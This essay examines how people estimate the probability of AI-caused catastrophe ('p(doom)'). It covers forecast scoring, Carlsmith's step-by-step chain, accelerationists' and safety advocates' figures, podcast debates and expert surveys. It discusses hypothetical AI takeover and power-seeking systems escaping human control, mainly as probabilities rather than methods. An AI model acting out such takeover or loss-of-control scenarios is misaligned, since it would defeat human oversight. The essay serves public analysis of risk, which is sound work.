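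A bet on extinction has to work differently, because the winner could not collect. Shapira suggested that a sceptic give him $1,000 now. If the world still existed in 20 years, Shapira would pay back something like double the sum plus 5 per cent interest. With interest compounded every year, that is about $5,300, a return of nearly 9 per cent a year. Many people who don't expect the world to end borrow at that rate, so the terms Shapira would accept depend on how much he wants the cash now as well as on his p(doom). The sceptic also has to worry about whether Shapira will pay.

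### How many forecasts does it take to check a forecaster?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10 per cent likely happen about a tenth of the time. People compare forecasters using scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

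Suppose Ann and Bob forecast the same long list of unlikely events. Ann always says 1 per cent and Bob always says 5 per cent.

| | Ann's score (1%) | Bob's score (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.9801 | 0.9025 |
| The event does not happen | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

Ann gains 0.0024 on Bob each time a forecast event doesn't happen and loses 0.0776 each time one does, so a single event cancels her gains from about 32 that didn't happen. Bob therefore gets the better score if more than 3 per cent of the events happen.

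If the true rate is 5 per cent, Bob should win, but bad luck can keep him behind for a long time. After 100 independent events he has only about a 74 per cent chance of being ahead. It takes roughly 320 events to raise that chance to 96 per cent.

Ann and Bob's extinction forecasts can be scored on only one event. Ann gave humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving to 2100, and Bob gave it 95. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare their forecasts. If it survives, Ann will have the better score, but the outcome will favour her view by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

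Ann and Bob could try to prove their skill on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a habit of exaggerating rare dangers would be "simply empirically undetectable" even in a very long record. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that you would need on the order of a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster will get a better Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely.

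These totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes most of the difference between their scores luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent. If *e* is the 1 per cent floor, the average gap between their Brier scores on those events is *e*²/3, and the variance of the gap is about *e*³/3. The test would then need about 2.7 × (*e*³/3) ÷ (*e*²/3)² = 8.1/*e* such events, or roughly 800. Only one question in a hundred is of this kind, so the full list would have about 80,000 questions, and the logarithmic score gives a similar total. A large forecasting site could skip the questions on which the forecasters agree and collect only the 800.

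So a record can show whether someone exaggerates rare events in general, but not whether they exaggerate this one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. You wouldn't believe it, because skill with elections has nothing to do with aliens. A single bad forecast would also barely affect the record. If a forecaster with 1,000 resolved questions gave a 50 per cent chance to something that had almost no chance of happening, their average Brier score would worsen by only about 0.00025.

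Forecasters also become well calibrated by practising on questions that resolve soon, where they can learn from similar cases and get regular feedback on their mistakes. Shapira told his guests that when the prediction market Manifold gave events a 70 per cent chance, about 68 per cent of them happened. Masrani replied that he had seen an analysis showing such accuracy only over short periods, perhaps a year, and that Tetlock himself considers forecasts beyond ten years futile. Both men were quoting from memory. Even if Shapira's figure is exact, it may not apply to p(doom) estimates, because most of them cover decades and a forecaster who gives one may never learn whether it was any good.

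Short-term questions about AI may still help show whose forecasts deserve attention. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argued that probabilities make it possible to track who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI milestones, if the questions are clear enough to resolve. Someone who keeps predicting correctly what AI will be able to do next year deserves more attention on when superintelligence might arrive, but that record is much weaker evidence that they can predict whether people could control it.

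The way forecasts are scored can also make an honest p(doom) look alarmingly high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to choose the upper end of their range, since anyone who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. Strictly, as they explain in a footnote, it rewards the average of the range, but this can be far above what the forecaster thinks most likely. If you are 90 per cent sure that the risk is 0.1 per cent, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent, your average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 30, or about 3 per cent.

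### Does it help to split the estimate into steps?

Verdon wanted doomers to give a probability for every step on the way to catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate at least has that form. He multiplied six probabilities, ranging from 40 to 95 per cent, and got about 5 per cent.

Each of the six is still a judgement, though, and small changes to all of them can change the result considerably. Raising each by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100 per cent, gives 12.7 per cent. Lowering each by ten points gives 1.6 per cent. It would be hard to prove that any of Carlsmith's premises should be given 40 per cent rather than 50, so the 5 per cent is best treated as a rough figure. Changes of about that size would be enough to reach Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10 per cent.

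Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

One cause of the mistake is that people forget to update their estimates after each step. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The chance of heads on the first toss is 75 per cent, and if you use that figure for five tosses in a row, you get 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The true chance of five heads is about 52 per cent, because each head makes it more likely that the coin is the two-headed one. Trump's campaign was similar, since a candidate who gets past the first few hurdles is probably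 stronger than you thought. In Carlsmith's chain, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have failed to control them, and the probability of the next step has to reflect that. People also tend to avoid numbers close to 100 per cent, even for steps that are nearly certain, and over a long chain these small underestimates multiply into a large one.

Carlsmith's chain also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power for themselves, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus or a government using it to rule forever. If the chain has a 5 per cent chance of happening and two other independent routes have 3 per cent each, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97), or nearly 11 per cent. A chain can also give too high an answer, for instance if it omits a point at which people could notice the danger and switch the systems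 off.

Even so, critics can dispute more in a chain of estimates than in a bare "5 per cent". An engineer can challenge Carlsmith's claim that safe systems are harder to build, and an economist can challenge his claim about incentives.

This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about what governments may do. They don't object to p(doom) figures in academic work or private decisions. But they believe a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give restrictions on openly released AI models as an example. A company that loses business under such a rule is entitled to reasons, and a p(doom) without an explanation doesn't provide any. A chain of premises comes closer to providing them, although the company may reasonably reject some of the premises.

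Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, which is a political principle and doesn't follow from anything about probability. They also claim that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), which goes further than the principle requires. They promise to argue for this in a later essay, but it is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, so they have no past cases to base it on either.

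## What happens when safety advocates demand a number from accelerationists?

Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who would restrict AI to justify the estimate behind the restriction. Many safety advocates, in turn, ask accelerationists for the estimate behind their wish to develop AI quickly.

### The case for asking back

Building AI faster makes sense only if the gains are worth the added danger. Accelerationists believe they are, so they must think the danger is small enough, and that is an estimate even if they have never put a figure on it. As long as they don't state one, they have no figure to defend, and their opponents take all the criticism. A safety advocate who says 30 per cent has to explain why it isn't 3, and will look foolish if decades pass without a disaster.

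The gains that accelerationists promise can even be used to estimate how much added risk of extinction is acceptable. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that people who avoid building beneficial AI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma", since it could cure human diseases. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose AI could prevent all these deaths, and hurrying would bring it a year sooner. Counting only people alive today, hurrying would save more lives than it took, on average, if it raised the chance of extinction by less than 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. Anyone who makes Goertzel's argument should be able to say whether they think the added risk is above or below that.

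Whether to speed up or slow down depends on how much speed changes the risk, but p(doom) measures the total risk, so it is not quite the right number to ask for. A person might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if their country hurries and 12 per cent if it slows down and a reckless rival develops advanced AI first. They would want to hurry, even though their p(doom) is as high as that of many safety advocates. Other people support fast development on principle, much as some defend free speech without estimating the harm each speech will do. Few of them would stick to the principle if they thought the chance of extinction was 90 per cent, so most have a limit, but it may be far above what they think the risk is.

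### Who has to prove what?

Accelerationists usually reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts a catastrophe or wants a law to prevent one. Andreessen takes this view when he complains that his opponents resort to saying he can't prove a catastrophe won't happen.

Some also refuse because they think any answer would lend the question credibility it doesn't deserve. In December 2025 the software engineer Devin Elliot argued on Shapira's show that fearing an AI takeover is as irrational as fearing that your car will sprout wings and fly away, according to the episode notes of Doom Debates. One chapter of the episode is titled "I Do Not Have a P(Doom)". Elliot has a point about the risk of answering. If somebody insists on knowing the probability that your car will sprout wings and kill everyone, and you say one in a billion to be polite, they can multiply that by eight billion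 people and announce that you expect eight deaths.

But the burden of proof only determines who has to persuade whom. A judge who thinks a defendant is 60 per cent likely to be guilty still has to acquit. An accelerationist could consistently say "about 5 per cent, and it's still your job to convince me". The burden of proof is a reason to resist a law, and perhaps to decline to give a number, but it doesn't show that someone has no estimate. Andreessen also has a burden of proof himself, because he argues that AI will save the world, which is a forecast.

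Governments place the burden of proof differently for different products. A drug company has to convince regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while a software company can release a photo editor without asking anyone, mainly because medicines are more dangerous. People need at least a rough idea of how dangerous AI is to decide which of the two it should be treated like, so they cannot use the burden of proof to avoid the question. Elliot's comparison has the same weakness. Everyone agrees that cars don't grow wings, but the two sides disagree about whether an AI takeover is that far-fetched.

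### Zero, one in ten thousand and 12 per cent

People who want AI development to go ahead have given very different answers. Public tables list Andreessen's p(doom) as 0 per cent, citing Andrew Marantz's March 2024 New Yorker article, "Among the A.I. Doomsayers".

Zero sounds like the modest answer of a man who declines to worry. Taken literally, it is a stronger claim than any safety advocate's figure short of 100 per cent, because no evidence could ever change it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, works like this:

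new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99 per cent, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. This is equivalent to odds of 9,999 to 1 in favour of doom. Each independent piece of good news that is twice as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't should halve those odds. After fourteen such pieces, Yampolskiy should think survival more likely than doom. No evidence can change the estimate of someone who starts at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such answers Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

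Andreessen may only have meant that the chance was too small to bother with. He also calls the idea a category error, and people don't usually give probabilities for category errors. But he could be wrong about that. If he were 99 per cent sure of his argument, and would put p(doom) at 10 per cent if it failed, his overall figure would be at least 0.01 × 0.10, or one in a thousand.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has long dismissed extinction warnings but left some room for doubt. TechRadar reported in April 2024 that he put the risk below 0.01 per cent and considered it less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. The asteroid comparison implies a much lower risk if Toby Ord's estimate is right. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million this century, a hundredth of LeCun's 0.01 per cent ceiling.

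In 2026 LeCun wrote on X that any guess was a wild one, but that p(doom) was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner reported. This is much vaguer than a number, because people disagree widely about the chance of nuclear war. Shapira's *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* puts the chance of a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age at 1 per cent a year, which is 1 − 0.99<sup>25</sup>, or about 22 per cent, over 25 years. Someone who accepted that figure and thought AI doom a fifth as likely would have a p(doom) of more than 4 per cent. LeCun probably means something far smaller, but people with very different estimates could all agree with his statement.

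Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave 12 per cent on Doom Debates in August 2025, which Shapira called "a pretty sane estimate". Buterin promotes "d/acc", a version of accelerationism in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His figure is slightly above the one in ten that Ord gives for AI, so he is about as worried as some well-known safety advocates, but he still wants some technologies to move faster.

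### A show built around the question

Shapira is a software entrepreneur who has read Yudkowsky since 2007 and puts his own p(doom) at 50 per cent by 2050. He started Doom Debates in 2024, and it had reached 167 episodes by early June 2026. A recurring segment, "What's Your P(Doom)?™", has its own chant.

Shapira presents the case for doom as a train ride. Each stop is a reason to reject the argument and get off, such as the belief that machines will never outthink people, or that a more intelligent machine would be kinder. Early stops concern whether a superintelligence could kill everyone, and later ones whether it would. Shapira asks guests for their number near the start to learn roughly how sceptical they are, and again at the end to see whether their view has changed.

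A change in a guest's p(doom) also makes a good episode title. In March 2026 Shapira's *Doom Debates* ran an episode about the economist Noah Smith called "This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!" A tenfold rise could be from 0.1 to 1 per cent, or from 5 to 50 per cent. Guests seldom shift that much. The notes for an episode with Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry, call it "EXTREMELY rare" for an AI optimist to revise his beliefs during the conversation.

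Shapira grades his guests' answers. He counts anything from 5 to 95 per cent as sane and says most guests sensibly choose a double-digit number. He finds 3 per cent or 0.01 per cent indefensible. He remembers hearing roughly the lower figure from Dean Ball, who debated Max Tegmark on the show about banning superintelligence. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira called Hanson's figure of under 1 per cent "shockingly different" from his own. He has also explained that he says 50 per cent partly to express how overconfident he thinks the people at 0.01 per cent are. A guest who knows Shapira's scale may also choose a number partly to send a message to the other side.

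Shapira can only press people who agree to appear on his show. He complains that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gives friendly interviews but avoids one-on-one debates.

### Destiny's two answers

Steven Bonnell, a political streamer known as Destiny, appeared on Shapira's show on 17 February 2026. He is not an accelerationist, and said he hadn't read deeply into the arguments on either side. About three minutes in, according to the transcript of *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, the host asked him for a wild guess, which could be "off by a factor of ten".

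Destiny asked what event Shapira meant, over what time span, and whether only AI counted. Shapira replied that doom was "a variable definition", roughly the permanent end of humanity's future, and that Destiny could take the question wherever he wanted. Shapira gave no time span, so Destiny had to define the question himself, and he answered two versions of it. He put the chance that no humans are left in a hundred years, from AI or any other cause, at under 1 per cent, and the chance of a disaster that leaves less than a tenth of humanity alive at under 5 per cent.

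They then argued for most of an hour. Destiny readily agreed that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone, but said he hadn't seen anything yet that looked like a threat to humanity. Shapira asked how likely he was to see a warning shot, an alarming event short of extinction, within ten years. Destiny first said less than 5 per cent. After wondering whether AI bots had already influenced American politics, he raised his estimate to between 15 and 25 per cent in the next five to ten years. He gave people a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of AI after such a shock.

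Multiplying the remaining 10 per cent by 15 to 25 per cent gives a 1.5 to 2.5 per cent chance of a warning shot followed by doom, which is already more than the 1 per cent he had allowed for all causes of extinction in a century. He did say that he had to be optimistic because he was human, so the 90 per cent may have reflected his determination to be hopeful more than what he expected to happen.

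At the end, Shapira asked Destiny for his probability of AI doom in the next twenty years. Destiny said, "I'll up it to five percent", and Shapira cheered.

That is a bigger increase than it sounds, because the time span had shrunk from a hundred years to twenty. At a steady yearly risk, 5 per cent in twenty years is about 23 per cent in a century. Neither man said which event the new figure referred to. Destiny had raised the yearly risk at least 25-fold if he still meant extinction, and at least fivefold if he now meant a disaster that kills more than nine-tenths of humanity. Moments later he said his views were conceptually still pretty much where they had been.

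He also said a serious hacking attack or a physically destructive event would raise his p(doom) by 20 or 30 points almost at once. That doesn't fit with the 5 per cent either. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of such an event, and would then put p(doom) at 30 per cent, that possibility alone contributes 6 per cent. Still, it was the most informative thing he told Shapira, because listeners learned that he was waiting for visible damage and that further arguments about what AI might do were unlikely to move him much.

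Shapira told him that 5 per cent was the lower edge of the "sane zone", and that 2 per cent would have meant giving odds of 49 to 1, "an insane bet". Those odds are not unusual in themselves, since home insurers work with much longer ones. Destiny suggested that most people only understand zero, 50 and 100 per cent, and that very sophisticated people also understand 25 and 75. If he is right, someone who says 2 per cent and someone who says 5 per cent may believe the same thing.

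Destiny also questioned Shapira about his own p(doom), which Shapira put at 50 per cent over roughly the next 25 years. Destiny asked whether anyone had challenged him to bet his entire net worth on it. Shapira replied that people had tried. He said that if his p(doom) were 99 per cent, he would happily take a million dollars now and promise to pay back ten million later, but at 50 per cent he was still saving for retirement.

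### Goertzel's π per cent

Ben Goertzel, who wrote the line about his grandmother, is a better test of the demand. He helped establish research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in all areas, and now leads SingularityNET, which works on decentralised AI. He expects human-level AI by about 2029 and systems far more capable than us within a few years of that. He accepts that these systems could kill everyone, and thinks that much less capable AI could do so too if somebody connected it to the wrong weapons.

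Asked for his p(doom) in the episode of 19 May 2026, Goertzel said the question was not very useful because "we don't have any rational way to estimate that". He said that if he had to pick a number, he would pick π per cent, adding that "pi is a very nice number". He was declining to give an estimate, but someone compiling a table could still list him at 3.14 per cent, which looks more precise than almost any serious estimate.

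According to the transcript of his *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira went on to ask Goertzel whether LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent was reasonable. Goertzel said perhaps, but that it seemed optimistic about geopolitics. He thought that even without AGI, new weapons and warlike leaders made the chance of doom higher than that. Shapira also asked whether there was at least a 10 per cent chance that civilisation would go catastrophically wrong by 2100. Goertzel said he didn't know how to calculate it, though 0.0001 per cent "feels wrong". He saw no need to try, because "it wouldn't change my actions in life in any way".

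Shapira argued that how much risk to take with AI should depend on how likely humanity was to destroy itself anyway. If the chance was 80 per cent, even very dangerous AI might be worth trying as a last hope. If it was only 10 per cent, there was more reason to be careful. Goertzel answered that trying to pinpoint such odds was "a fool's game".

Shapira then stopped asking for a probability and asked Goertzel which way he would turn a dial that could speed up or slow down AI progress. "I would hope for a better dial", Goertzel said, since everything depended on who was building the AI. Shapira specified that the dial would let everyone make their breakthroughs in half the time. Goertzel said he would then speed it up, because he thought his own group would reach AGI before the big technology companies and the Chinese government, and would still get there first if everyone went twice as fast.

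Listeners learned far more from this than from π per cent. Goertzel's support for speed depends on his group winning, and on its AI being kinder than the others. He most fears the period just after the first human-level AI, when rival leaders might use such systems against each other. Turning up the dial would speed up those leaders' projects too. Suppose that going faster lowers the risk by some amount if his group wins and raises it by the same amount if a rival does. Turning up the dial is then a good idea only if his group is more likely to win than all its rivals combined. Many people in the industry would dispute that it is, and they could do so without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Shapira remarked that Goertzel had "skin in the game" but did not ask how likely his group was to win.

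When next asked whether he would call himself an accelerationist, Goertzel said he was "more d/acc than e/acc". He thought accelerating the right sort of AGI would reduce existential risk, while accelerating the wrong sort could be bad in both the short and the long term. So he compares the risk with and without the kind of AGI he favors, though he won't put a number on either.

### What Leahy asked Verdon instead

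Verdon, who had told Fridman he had no p(doom), has debated safety advocates directly. In September 2023, before Doom Debates existed, Shapira joined him and other e/acc figures for a live audio discussion on X. Shapira (2025) released the recording more than two years later as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*. The chapter "The 5% Probability of Doom by GPT-5" begins about a minute after Verdon joins, and a chapter on chaos theory and the limits of prediction begins six minutes later. Humanity survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but, as with Ann and Bob, a single survival is almost no evidence about whose forecast was better.

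Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who co-founded the open-source group EleutherAI and has put p(doom) at 90 per cent or more, debated Verdon for nearly three hours in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, an episode of Machine Learning Street Talk published on 3 February 2024. None of the episode's listed chapters is about p(doom). Leahy or Verdon might have asked for a figure in passing, perhaps in the late chapter on existential risks, but it was not the focus of the debate.

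Leahy concentrated on whether Verdon would accept any limits. A chapter called "Should any tech be banned?" begins less than two minutes into the debate. Later chapters cover leaded petrol, open-source designs for the F-16 fighter jet, and a method for causing false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space falls into a lower-energy state and destroys everything in its path. The chapter on risk tolerances lasts only two and a half minutes.

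Examples like these avoid Verdon's objection that nobody can calculate the odds, because the person who invents the example also decides what the technology does. If a machine is certain to destroy the universe, there are no odds to calculate. If Verdon agrees to ban it, he has accepted that some technologies are too dangerous to leave to the market, and the two men can argue about whether AI is one of them. If he doesn't, he sounds absurd. But he can agree to ban the machine and still think AI is nothing like it, and then they are back to estimating how dangerous AI is.

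The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes on the debate, found in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* (2024) that Verdon kept moving between reasonable claims and much stronger ones, and both debaters used the phrase "bait and switch". At his most reasonable, Verdon was willing to discuss how much risk or control was acceptable, and his picture of the world was surprisingly close to Leahy's. Mowshowitz has a high p(doom) himself and was hardly neutral, but he conceded that some of Leahy's questions were "somewhat gotcha-like" and that Verdon had asked Leahy good questions that lacked good answers.

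The agreement did not last. During the debate, Leahy said that society has to set bounds on competition, and pointed out that the state ultimately enforces such bounds with violence. Verdon told him then only that the remark was a mistake, but later accused him online of grandstanding and calling for violence. Mowshowitz considered that reading nonsense.

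## What are people counting when they give a figure?

Destiny asked Shapira what the question meant before giving a figure, but most guests name a number without asking. Interviewers and people who compile tables then put it beside other people's numbers, even though the speakers may have answered different questions. Isaac King complained about this ambiguity on LessWrong in January 2024.

One set of beliefs can produce very different figures. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence by 2036. If that happens, she puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30 per cent, and she thinks half of all takeovers would end in extinction. She gives another 10 per cent to some other permanent catastrophe, such as a dictatorship that uses the AI to rule forever.

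| What somebody asks Maya | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will a superintelligence built by 2036 wipe out humanity? | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Will one take over, whether or not people survive? | 0.5 × 0.3 | 15% |
| Will one lead to any permanent catastrophe? | 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) | 20% |
| If somebody does build one by 2036, will it lead to a permanent catastrophe? | 0.3 + 0.1 | 40% |

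A public table could list Maya at 7.5 per cent and someone who agrees with her about everything at 40. The figure also depends on the period it covers. If Maya is 90 per cent sure that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, and thinks a later one would be just as dangerous, her figure for a permanent catastrophe at any time is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent.

### Extinction, takeover or a ruined future

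Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI alignment nonprofit, and later led research at the US AI Safety Institute. People asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome so often that in April 2023 he published separate answers to several versions of the question.

He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 points for AI systems that people build and 7 for even smarter systems that those AIs build later. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeovers accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. That total consists of the 22 points for takeovers, the 9 for mass deaths from other causes, and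 15 for mistakes such as a permanent dystopia.

Within a week The Independent ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'", and public tables still list Christiano at 50 per cent. A reader could easily read that as an even chance that everybody dies. Christiano put the chance that most people die at less than half that figure, and in about half of the takeovers he imagined, most people survive.

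He also warned readers not to rely on his numbers, saying that they had "0.5 significant figures", that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next, and that only the 15 per cent for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job. The estimates are also more than three years old. In September 2026 he said, without giving a number, that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

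People also differ in how much of their p(doom) is extinction. Vitalik Buterin's p(doom) is 12 per cent, and a listener who compared his figures with Christiano's noted that Buterin also gave at least 9 per cent to extinction by 2050. Extinction therefore makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's p(doom), while the death of most humans makes up at most 43 per cent of Christiano's (20 of 46 percentage points). Christiano's p(doom) is almost four times Buterin's, but his figure for mass death is only about twice Buterin's.

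A figure also depends on which causes of doom it counts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill us all. In a reply on LessWrong, *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, one critic gives a p(doom) of 2.6 per cent, but defines it as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The critic sees about an 8 per cent chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Under the broader definition that many other people use, which includes both risks, the critic's p(doom) is around 10 per cent.

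Dario Amodei's best-known figure isn't tied to a specific event. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent dictatorship. Some people might also include a pandemic that killed a hundred million people and left the rest to rebuild. Amodei could well think extinction less likely than someone who says 15 per cent and means only extinction.

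"Catastrophe" can mean something far milder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. Scribner's article about how AI could kill us all includes a chart of the study's results, with dangerous AI capabilities at the top at 21.5 per cent. Someone skimming the article could mistake that number for a p(doom).

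### By when, and if what happens?

Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten for badly aligned AI covers the century to 2120. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, from September 2026, covers only the next ten years. At a steady rate, Ord's risk comes to about 1 per cent a decade, so although the two figures look alike, Hubinger's implies about ten times as much risk over the next decade.

Few people expect a steady rate, though, because most think the danger depends on when somebody builds powerful enough AI. Christiano counts his ten years from when powerful AI arrives. You can't turn his 46 per cent into a probability for 2050 without knowing when he expects such AI.

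A longer time span can make opponents look much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For the period up to 2100, the two groups were about 25 percentage points apart, with the sceptics putting the risk at around 0.1 per cent. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30. The longer question also covered more outcomes, including disasters that kill at least half of humanity, so the extra time explains only part of the change. Still, a sceptic who says 0.1 per cent may be talking only about this century, while listeners think the figure covers all time.

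Some figures apply only if a particular thing happens. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a figure of 50 per cent in October 2026, conditional on somebody creating a superintelligence. Public tables list Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, at 10 to 90 per cent. The range comes from a 2022 essay about what would happen if somebody developed transformative AI very soon. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of a takeover in that case below 10 per cent or above 90. He was describing how confident it is reasonable to be, but the tables present the range as his own estimate.

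Yoshua Bengio explained to ABC News in Australia in July 2023 how he got "around, like, 20 per cent". He gave AI a 50 per cent chance of reaching human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50 per cent chance that either AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The product is more than 25 per cent, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that such an attack fails. If all of his 20 per cent depends on AI reaching human level within the decade, his figure for a world where it does is 40 per cent. His figure also includes people using AI as a weapon, which the LessWrong critic's 2.6 per cent leaves out.

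The figure also depends on how hard people try to prevent the disaster. Christiano's 22 per cent for takeover assumes a realistic effort. When a reader asked about a world with no policy effort, he said perhaps 50 per cent, and 80 to 90 per cent if the neglect continued indefinitely. He admitted that "no effort" was hard to define, since even a company that cares only about profit wants a product that does what customers ask. Two advocates with the same beliefs can still give figures as different as 22 and 50 per cent if one is warning about what happens if nobody acts and the other is forecasting what will happen, including the action that such warnings provoke.

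### Your own judgement or everyone's?

Geoffrey Hinton gave two figures at a question-and-answer session in June 2024. His own impression was more than 50 per cent, but he lowered it to between 10 and 20 per cent when he took other people's views into account.

Suppose Hinton's own figure is 50 per cent and he thinks other experts typically say 5. If he gives his own opinion 22 per cent of the weight and theirs the rest, he gets about 15 per cent (0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5 = 14.9). Averaging like this is sensible when deciding what to do, because well-informed people who disagree with you may know something you don't. But to learn what Hinton himself has concluded from half a century of work on neural networks, you need the 50 per cent figure.

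Deferring to others can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one researcher's own estimate is 50 per cent and another's is 2 per cent. They talk and, out of respect for each other, both adopt the average, so each tells journalists 26 per cent. A journalist who interviews them separately will think two experts independently reached the same answer, when neither researcher's own evidence points to it.

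In August 2026 Hinton again gave 10 to 20 per cent, this time on CNN, but said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reported. He called the numbers a "gut feeling". Averaging many guesses can cancel some errors, but only if people made them separately.

AI systems' answers are an extreme example of borrowed opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 human researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. About a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys,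 experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written.

### What AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers

Those human answers come from a survey by AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three questions about extinction. Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100 per cent among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

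| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, if machines surpass human workers at everything | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

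The answers are similar enough to show that a typical AI researcher does not consider the danger negligible, but they are not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers asked about control gave higher estimates than those asked the general question. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce, and the 2022 survey had a similar gap.

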